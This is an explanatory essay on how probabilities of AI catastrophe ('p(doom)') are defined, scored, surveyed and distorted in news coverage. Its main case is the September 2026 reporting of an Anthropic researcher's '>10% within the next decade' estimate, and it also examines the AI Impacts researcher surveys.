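# How probabilities of AI catastrophe are reported, and what gets left out

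## What a probability of AI catastrophe is and what determines its weight

A probability of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate, between 0 and 100%, of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster near that scale. Researchers and journalists call it p(doom), with "p" for probability. The term began almost as a joke around 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. It spread in 2023, when well-known researchers started to warn the public about AI.

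Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, written for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) collected estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gave no percentage but said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of this variation must be real disagreement about AI, but some comes from people using the same term for different questions. Readers can't distinguish the two from a percentage alone.

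### Belief and frequency

Some probabilities are frequencies, which come from counting. When an insurer puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 1,000, that is in effect the share of houses that burned among the many in its records. Other probabilities measure how confident someone is, which philosophers call a degree of belief. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, uses the example of a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin already shows heads or tails, so "50%" describes the person's ignorance of which side is up.

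A probability of AI catastrophe has to be a degree of belief, because nobody can line up a thousand civilisations that built advanced AI and count the ones that perished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) discusses this difficulty as the "problem of the single case": a coin that someone tosses exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair it is. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted the consequence. For him the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all". By that standard p(doom) is meaningless too, but so is the chance that a particular candidate wins the next election, and few people would give that up. (Some philosophers hold that a single event can have a physical chance of its own, as one radium atom seems to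 have a chance of decaying. No physical theory supplies such a chance for the effects of AI.)

Counting a broader class of events would give a frequency, but while the counting is objective, choosing the class is again a matter of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80, which changes depending on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The choice makes a starker difference for AI. The frequency of human extinction so far is zero if one counts AI as another new technology, but the precedents look much worse if one counts it as the arrival of a more capable competitor, as humans were for the Neanderthals.

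A degree of belief can still be exact. On the standard analysis, a person believes something to degree 10% if they consider 10 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. This constrains the numbers somewhat. Suppose someone prices a ticket on human extinction at 12 cents and a ticket on the death of at least a tenth of humanity at 8 cents. Extinction would include the death of a tenth, so a trader could sell them the first ticket, buy the second from them, and on paper come out at least 4 cents ahead whatever happens. Beliefs that can't be exploited this way are coherent. Coherence only rules out inconsistency, so coherent beliefs can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a person could give a probability of 0.999 to the idea that a certain sentence rules the universe and still be coherent.

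### The event, the date and the condition

"A 10% chance of doom" is too loosely defined to turn out right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years studying expert predictions, found that many experts were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline, or horizon.

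People often state a p(doom) without specifying the outcome or the time frame. Some speakers mean literal extinction, Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists further readings: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. In an example from a reader's comment under the essay, Alice says 90%, thinking of a future in which humans lose power but survive, while Bob says 5%, thinking of a future in which everyone dies. Both conclude that they disagree, even though they believe much the same things about AI.

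The size of the effect is visible within a single group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, questions a standing panel of AI experts in waves, and the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers from May and June 2026:

| Event caused by AI | By | Assuming | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | slow AI progress | 0.08% |
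| Same | 2030 | rapid AI progress | 1% |
| Same | 2050 | slow AI progress | 1% |
| Same | 2050 | rapid AI progress | 5% |
| Same | 2100 | slow AI progress | 2% |
| Same | 2100 | rapid AI progress | 10% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | nothing in particular | 62% |

A reporter could write that experts put the risk of an AI disaster at 62% or at 0.08%, and both numbers would come from the same survey.

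Most rows of the table are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. In the table, "slow" describes a world where AI is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" describes one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Without any assumption about progress, the experts' median for 2050 was 2%, between the conditional forecasts of 1% and 5%, so quoting the 5% without its condition more than doubles their forecast.

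Even careful writers can easily change the time frame or the event when they report a probability. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity over the following ten years. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later wrote "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

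### Where the numbers come from

The simplest source of a probability is one person's statement in an interview or a post. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a probability of 10 to 20%, while telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and summarise the answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in this way.

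A forecasting panel is a group recruited to make forecasts on precisely worded questions, usually with written reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* defines superforecasters by their "track record of predictive accuracy over short time horizons". A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 10%. An ensemble of AI models pools the forecasts of several systems. In the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The Institute then publishes the median of four models' forecasts.

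Cost and convenience strongly affect which sources are available for a given question. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions and can take on almost any question immediately. Alexander thinks the main thing left to learn is how well that skill carries over to less traditional questions.

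Anyone who collects many opinions has to reduce them to one figure, and the choice of average can affect that figure more than the opinions do. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 12%. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 6%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. If the fifth person changes 12% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% and the median stays at 5%.

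Neither the median nor the mean is the correct average. A single careless or extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median also doesn't show that one person in five now expects a catastrophe, which a reader might well want to know. When most answers are low and a few are very high, the mean is higher than the median, so a writer can make the same group sound calm or frightened by choosing which average to report.

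### Stakes, depth and track record

Suppose a weather presenter on local television and a stranger at a bus stop both tell you that there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. Most people would rightly plan a picnic around the presenter's forecast and ignore the stranger's.

The presenter has stakes, because she could lose viewers, and eventually her job, if the forecasts keep failing. Her number has depth, because a weather service with many forecasters stands behind it. She also has a track record, because she has given a forecast every day for years and anyone can check how often it rained. The stranger may be a retired meteorologist, but you can't tell that from the "10%" alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a similar forecaster to explain what it means to treat someone as an expert: when you learn that she says 0.1, you adopt 0.1 yourself.

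Stakes can also pull a forecast away from the truth, so they add weight only where the forecaster gains by being correct. Harford retells the story of a court astrologer whom King Louis XI of France had decided to execute. Asked when he would die, the astrologer answered that it would be three days before the king, and so saved his life. His survival didn't depend on the prediction being accurate. A modern forecaster's prediction can similarly win attention or please an employer long before anyone finds out whether it was right.

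For a survey or panel, depth is the number of people who answered that particular question, which may be far fewer than took part overall. For a market, it is the money available to trade near the current price. In a thin market, where there is very little of this money, one small trade can move the price a long way.

A track record is only useful if it is complete. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, believed he could adapt Isaac Newton's ideas to predict the economy. According to Harford, the method did not work especially well, but Babson succeeded by heavily advertising the forecasts he got right.

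### Keeping score

A single forecast can hardly prove a forecaster wrong, since it will sometimes rain even when the chance really was 10%. Hundreds of forecasts give a much better test. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days she gave a 10% chance, and on about seven in ten of the days she gave 70%.

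Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill. In a town where it rains on 10 days out of 100, someone who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On a single question, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better.

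The lazy forecaster's average score over the hundred days is 0.09. A rival says 70% on each of the ten rainy days and 5% on each of the ninety dry ones. The rival is badly calibrated, since it rained every time the forecast was 70% and never when it was 5%, but scores about 0.011, roughly eight times better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection to calibration that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another even though the other gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower ones to everything false.

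The squaring is also meant to encourage honest reporting. Someone who believes that an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.13 if she reports 30%, and 0.10 if she reports zero. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to her expected score, so her expected score is lowest when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule.

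But this argument works only if the forecaster can receive the score of 0.81. If the event is human extinction, nobody will remain to record that score, and the only one she can ever receive is the score for survival, *q*², which is lowest when *q* is zero. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore report 0% whether she believed the probability was 1% or 90%. Bets on extinction have the same defect, because the winner could not collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

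Survivors could check forecasts of disasters short of extinction, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity, although most people now answering questions about 2100 won't live to see the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts also cover much smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from losses we can observe. That may be right, but someone who forecasts costly cyberattacks well could still be badly wrong about extinction without any Brier score showing it.

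## How one person's estimate becomes a headline

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

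These posts make different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, with a deadline of around 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability, ">10%", for the ten years to September 2036. That is a lower bound, so someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both honestly write it. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote the same night that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. Like Coxon, he gave no probability.

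Hubinger offered little reasoning for his figure. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he considered the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future AI that improves itself, but did not explain how it would kill everyone. Coxon gave more of an argument, which Stanciuc (2026) sets out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thinks researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making that decision alone. This argument about racing would be about as strong if the risk were 2% as if it were 20%, so it isn't evidence for or against Hubinger's number.

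### The first two days of coverage

Axios ran several articles about the posts, and their accounts differed. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers warning of destruction "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's. It then quoted all three posts accurately. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) correctly reported the event, probability and ten-year period in Hubinger's estimate. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) attributed one man's estimate to "Anthropic researchers", who were "placing the odds in the double-digits". Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", a far weaker claim than Hubinger's and one that few people would dispute.

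Semafor's first report, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), led with Coxon's phrase and had no number in its headline. Other outlets led with Hubinger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept his number in the headline but left out the ten-year timeframe. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), a story tagged "ai-assisted" on an Alaskan radio station's site, replaced both the number and the timeframe with "soon".

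The Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, was one of the most accurate, though it ran above a joke that the figure was slightly lower than the Jets' playoff odds. But according to the article's opening sentence, Hubinger had "reassured the public" that Anthropic is "trying its best". He says this at the start of a sentence in his post, then admits in the same sentence that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

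Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reproduced the full post but introduced it with a summary in which the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. Adding it makes his estimate conditional, and readers may suppose that the risk with safeguards is much smaller. The small site Auton AI News changed the original claims the most. Its headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date, although the key points below it attribute each statement to the right person.

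The table compares Hubinger's post with the wording eight of these articles used in their headlines or their own summaries of the warnings.

| Source | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Axios, *Anthropic insiders* | none | AI destroys humans | this decade |
| Axios, *3 ways* | "double-digits" | AI destroys humanity | none |
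| Scribner | "non-zero" | AI kills off humanity | next decade |
| Tom's Hardware | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next 10 years |
| CBS News | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | none |
| Maxwell | 10% | AI kills all humans | within 10 years |
| 650 KENI | none | AI kills all humans | "soon" |
| Chen | 10% | AI kills us | 2030 |

All eight articles kept the event more or less intact, but only three kept the ten-year timeframe. (The articles are not a random sample, so this proportion shouldn't be taken as an error rate for journalism.) The timeframe gets lost partly because "the decade" usually means the 2020s, while "a decade" means any ten years. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text.

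Suppose Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10% over ten years and he spread the risk evenly. The chance in any one year would be about 1%, and the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%, so restating his figure as "10% by 2030" more than doubles it. He probably wouldn't spread the risk evenly, but nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from what he wrote. A week later, Shendruk changed Hubinger's ten years to "by 2030" in a critique, apparently taking the date from Coxon.

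Many headlines also combined two of Hubinger's sentences into a "more than 10% chance" that AI "could" kill all humans. Hubinger almost certainly meant the probability that AI will do so, but the headlines, read literally, give the probability that it is possible.

Journalists also changed statements that had no numbers, though they did not always make them more alarming. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presents Coxon's report of other people's beliefs as his own claim. On the same day, the same magazine published a milder version, in which some people working on AI believe it "could threaten human life" (Fortune, 2026), a description that would also fit a single fatal accident. The Washington Times (2026) left out Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes", so he seemed to be talking only about extinction.

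The next day's Semafor story, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), included Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Christiano had written of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that most people could die. That would be terrible, but it would not be the human extinction mentioned in the headline.

Quoting a source in full doesn't guarantee that readers will get an accurate impression. The writer Cal Newport quoted all of Hubinger's post, but Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented a researcher's estimate of a danger as a threat by his employer.

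### What Amodei and Hinton originally said

Dario Amodei's 25% has circulated for longer, so its meaning has had more time to change. In 2023, according to the newsletter Newcomer, he put between 10% and 25% on the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". At an Axios event in September 2025, the interviewer Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He mentioned neither extinction nor a date. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely.

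Journalists reporting this had to decide what "badly" meant. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' post on X, which Windows Central reproduced, described the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". Windows Central called the answer a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* said Amodei meant a range of scenarios, from threats to "societal systems" to existential risks. Scribner's later description, a 10 to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", is closest to what Amodei said in 2023.

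The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in precise questions, changed the event in Amodei's estimate to human extinction and added a horizon, "the next few decades". It linked to the Axios report, which contains no such date. To show that forecasts "vary wildly", the Institute contrasted Amodei's figure with its expert panel's 2% for a catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Forecasts do vary a great deal, but some unknown part of this gap comes from the wording, because Amodei was answering a question about doom in general.

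Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% was also originally an estimate of the chance that AI takes over, which could happen without killing everyone. In 2025, TechSpot quoted him as agreeing with Elon Musk that there is such a chance "that these things will take over", and adding "that's just a wild guess". In September 2026, Axios' article on the extinction debate gave the same range as the chance of human extinction and left out his caveat that it was a guess. Another Axios article, by Scribner, included Hinton's remark to CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

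Hinton's comments on Hubinger's figure also changed slightly. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that he told the BBC a 10% risk of extinction seemed "not unreasonable". Zeteo's summary described it as a reasonable estimate. Someone can consider an estimate not unreasonable without sharing it.

### Lists of famous people's numbers

Lists of p(doom) figures put many such estimates side by side. Shendruk's table has Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at more than 0%, Amodei at 10 to 25%, and Musk at 10 to 30%. Two prominent campaigners on AI risk are much higher, with Dan Hendrycks at more than 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, which isn't what Amodei estimated. Lists also differ on Musk's number, which Axios gives as "as high as 20%".

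Without dates, similar beliefs can look completely different. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% appears in Scribner's list without a deadline. A steady risk of 10% per decade would reach 99.99% after about 870 years. Yampolskiy surely expects disaster much sooner, but a reader who sees his number next to Hubinger's can't tell how much of the difference comes from the time frame.

The lists also leave out people who don't have a quotable number. Yann LeCun compared the risk with that of nuclear war, a comparison that doesn't fit in a column of percentages. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction" but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. When Zeteo collected the posts, Wolfe's had about 506,000 views and Hubinger's had 40.2 million. Hubinger's post was easier to turn into a headline because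 it gave a number, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, since he also holds a more senior post and wrote first.

An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 60 believe the risk is 1%, 30 believe it is 10% and 10 believe it is 50%. Journalists quote one researcher from the first group, three from the second and five from the third. The median estimate is 1% among all the researchers but 50% among the nine quoted, even though every quotation is accurate and every speaker is sincere.

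Nobody has measured the real selection rates, but people who compile lists of estimates do encounter selection bias. Podcasts about AI safety, for example, tend to invite guests who are worried about it. A forum user called bardoonii, who collected estimates from podcasts, acknowledged that the collection had selection bias and asked for episodes featuring people whose estimates were below 5%.

### What the speakers stood to gain or lose

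Many people suspected that the September warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation that Axios said could reach $2 trillion. Critics argue that a company makes its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, and that regulation would favour already dominant firms.

The warnings could also have hurt the sale. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic must pause the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Later that month, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Companies list risks in documents for investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the planned warning is weaker evidence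 of sincerity than it sounds.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest in AI, though he criticised both companies. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says. But he lost them whether or not AI turns out to be deadly, so losing them gave him no particular reason to be accurate. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and he may well mean it too, though nobody can offer him that trade.

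Hubinger's incentives are harder to judge. He kept his job, and a high estimate makes his own team's research look more necessary. But few companies would want an employee to announce that they have no plan for their most dangerous product.

Stark warnings can also bring researchers attention. Coxon's opening post passed 150 million views, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread so far when many earlier warnings had not. A researcher who hopes to influence policy, or simply to be heard, can see that "we could all die" spreads further than a careful paragraph.

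Other pressures push public estimates down. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marks said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If both are right, the public numbers are lower than what insiders believe, but outsiders can't check private conversations. Some current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in videos for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. An employee who wants to be promoted might reasonably keep quiet about a high estimate.

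People who dismiss the warnings also have interests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. Michael could still be right about the risk, as could Hubinger despite the share sale. A speaker's incentives are a reason to look for other evidence, but they rarely show how far to adjust the number, or even in which direction.

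### Why state a number at all

Hubinger could have avoided most of this trouble by writing that extinction was "a real risk", but his readers would have learned much less. One person might use those words for a 1 in 1,000 chance and another for 1 in 2, and both could sign the same statement without noticing that they disagree. Axios' editors complained that the researchers' "vague warnings" were "impossible to validate or appraise", and the vaguest parts of those warnings were the ones without numbers.

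A number lets readers compare the risk with others they know. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used his own estimate of "at least" 10% in the same way when he called it "ridiculously high". He was arguing that nobody should accept a risk of that size, not claiming to have measured it. He couldn't have made that argument by saying only that there was "a real risk".

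Critics can also dispute a specific number. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills literally everyone. To answer him, Hubinger would have to break his estimate into parts. He might think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone, for a total of 10%. Someone who accepted the first figure but put the second at 1% would get 0.5%, and both would know that they disagreed about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, not about when it will arrive. Hubinger hasn't published such a breakdown, but his number gives people a reason to ask for one.

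The main drawback of giving a percentage is that it can look like a measurement, which is part of Shendruk's objection to p(doom). Speakers can reduce that risk by describing how they arrived at the number. Hinton gave a range, named the event and admitted he was guessing, all in one sentence short enough for a news report, though he left out the date.

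## What surveys of AI researchers measure and how they are quoted

Journalists tend to quote researchers who offer striking numbers, so quotations can't show what the field as a whole believes. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has tried to find out by asking everyone in the field the same question, in surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. When a news story reports that "AI researchers" see some chance of human extinction, the number often comes from one of these surveys.

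### Who answers which question

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal), regardless of their fame or views on risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

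"AI researcher" therefore means someone who recently published a paper at one of these venues, perhaps on image recognition or faster training. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Few specialise in the risks either. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the surveys, only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

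AI Impacts gives each question in its survey to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, to keep the length to about 15 minutes. For example, each person estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks that AI might learn, so each task received around 250 estimates.

Everyone does get two questions about catastrophe. One assumes that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks how likely the long-run effect on humanity is to be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other comes in three versions, and each person sees one at random. These are the median answers from 2023:

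| Outcome | Deadline | Who saw the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | none | everyone | 5% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | a random part | 5% |
| Same | 100 years | about a quarter | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | none | a random part | 10% |

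The 5% median has been stable across surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same median for an extremely bad outcome from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports it again, though it also mentions a similar survey by another team with a median of 2%. The figure is stable partly because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next.

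The medians don't combine into a single forecast. In 2016 they were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad, which add up to 80%. They needn't total 100% because AI Impacts took the median for each outcome separately, and the person who gave the median answer for one outcome usually didn't give it for the others.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 replies (17%). Far fewer people answered the two questions that are usually cited. About 149 answered the one about AI advances in general, with a median of 5%, and about 162 answered the one about humans' inability to control AI, with a median of 10%. The claim is based on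 the second question, for which at least half of the roughly 162 respondents gave a probability of 10% or higher.

Fewer than 4% of the people contacted answered the question, but that figure combines two very different losses. The fall from 4,271 to 738 happened because most people chose not to take part, and their reasons may have had something to do with their views. The fall from 738 to 162 happened at least partly because AI Impacts showed the question only to a random subset. The views of a random subset differ from those of the whole group only by chance, and the likely size of the difference is easy to calculate. If exactly half of all 738 respondents would have answered 10% or more, a random sample of 162 would usually have put the share between 42% and 58%, which is precise enough for a newspaper.

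The claim left out half of the event, which is a bigger problem than the small number of answers. The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a future where billions of people live comfortably but machines make every important decision and nobody can ever change that. Grace wanted the broader wording because she is interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Several respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind, which is some evidence that the share is low.

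The claim also relied on the version of the question with the highest median. Someone using one of the other versions could have written, just as accurately, that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance.

The 2023 survey, with a much larger sample, produced nearly the same result. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. "Between a third and a half" would have been a fair description of the whole survey, whereas "half" fairly described the answers to one question.

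### How the wording changes the answer

In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% when the question covered only loss of control of AI, but 5% when it covered any way AI could cause that outcome. This is odd because the broader question includes loss of control as well as other possibilities, such as someone using AI to build a weapon, so its probability must be at least as high.

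AI Impacts randomly assigned the two versions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. Because the assignment was random and the same gap appeared twice, the gap is unlikely to be luck. The narrow question probably made people think of a particular story, and an event seems more likely when you can picture how it would happen.

The doubling also looks more dramatic than it is. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. If 49 people in 100 say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5%, the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 98 haven't changed their minds. With real survey data, the share of people above some threshold is worth checking as well as the median.

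Wording has an even larger effect on questions about dates. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by each one. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The group given years put a 50% chance 34 years in the future, while the group given probabilities put it 17 years in the future. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

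They also asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The questions differed in other ways (people who got the occupation version first considered truck drivers, surgeons and a few other jobs), but it's hard to see how these differences could justify a 69-year gap.

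These questions are about AI's abilities, which the respondents study for a living. Most of them have thought much less about extinction, so their opinions about it are probably no more solid. Someone who answers "5%" may not have had a number in mind before taking the survey.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in an experiment with members of the public. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were then asked to state the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, their estimates were lower than those of people who answered in the usual way by a factor of almost a million.

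One explanation is that asking for percentages makes people's answers too high. People asked for a percentage are likely to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and someone who vaguely feels that extinction is very unlikely may put down 1 or 5 without meaning it literally. Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that many researchers had used 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He considered the median an upper limit on what they believe.

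The other explanation is that the examples made people's answers too low. People who have just read about lightning may assume that the experimenter expects a similarly low probability, and the "1 in X" format may encourage them to choose a large X. The participants got the examples and the new format together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, or which answers were closer to what people thought.

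Grace doubts that the AI Impacts surveys have this problem. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if those were attempts at tiny numbers too. And if people lowered their estimates as soon as they thought about other rare events, the researchers who have thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

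Her point about whole numbers works well against the rounding explanation but less well against Blake's suspicion, because a person who answers 5% to mean "I don't know" isn't rounding. The comparison with researchers who have thought about the subject is better evidence, but imperfect, because people who find the risk alarming have more reason to keep thinking about it. AI Impacts could settle much of this by asking a random part of its next sample to answer in odds.

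### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. A larger sample doesn't reduce this bias, so even a survey with 100,000 replies can be badly wrong.

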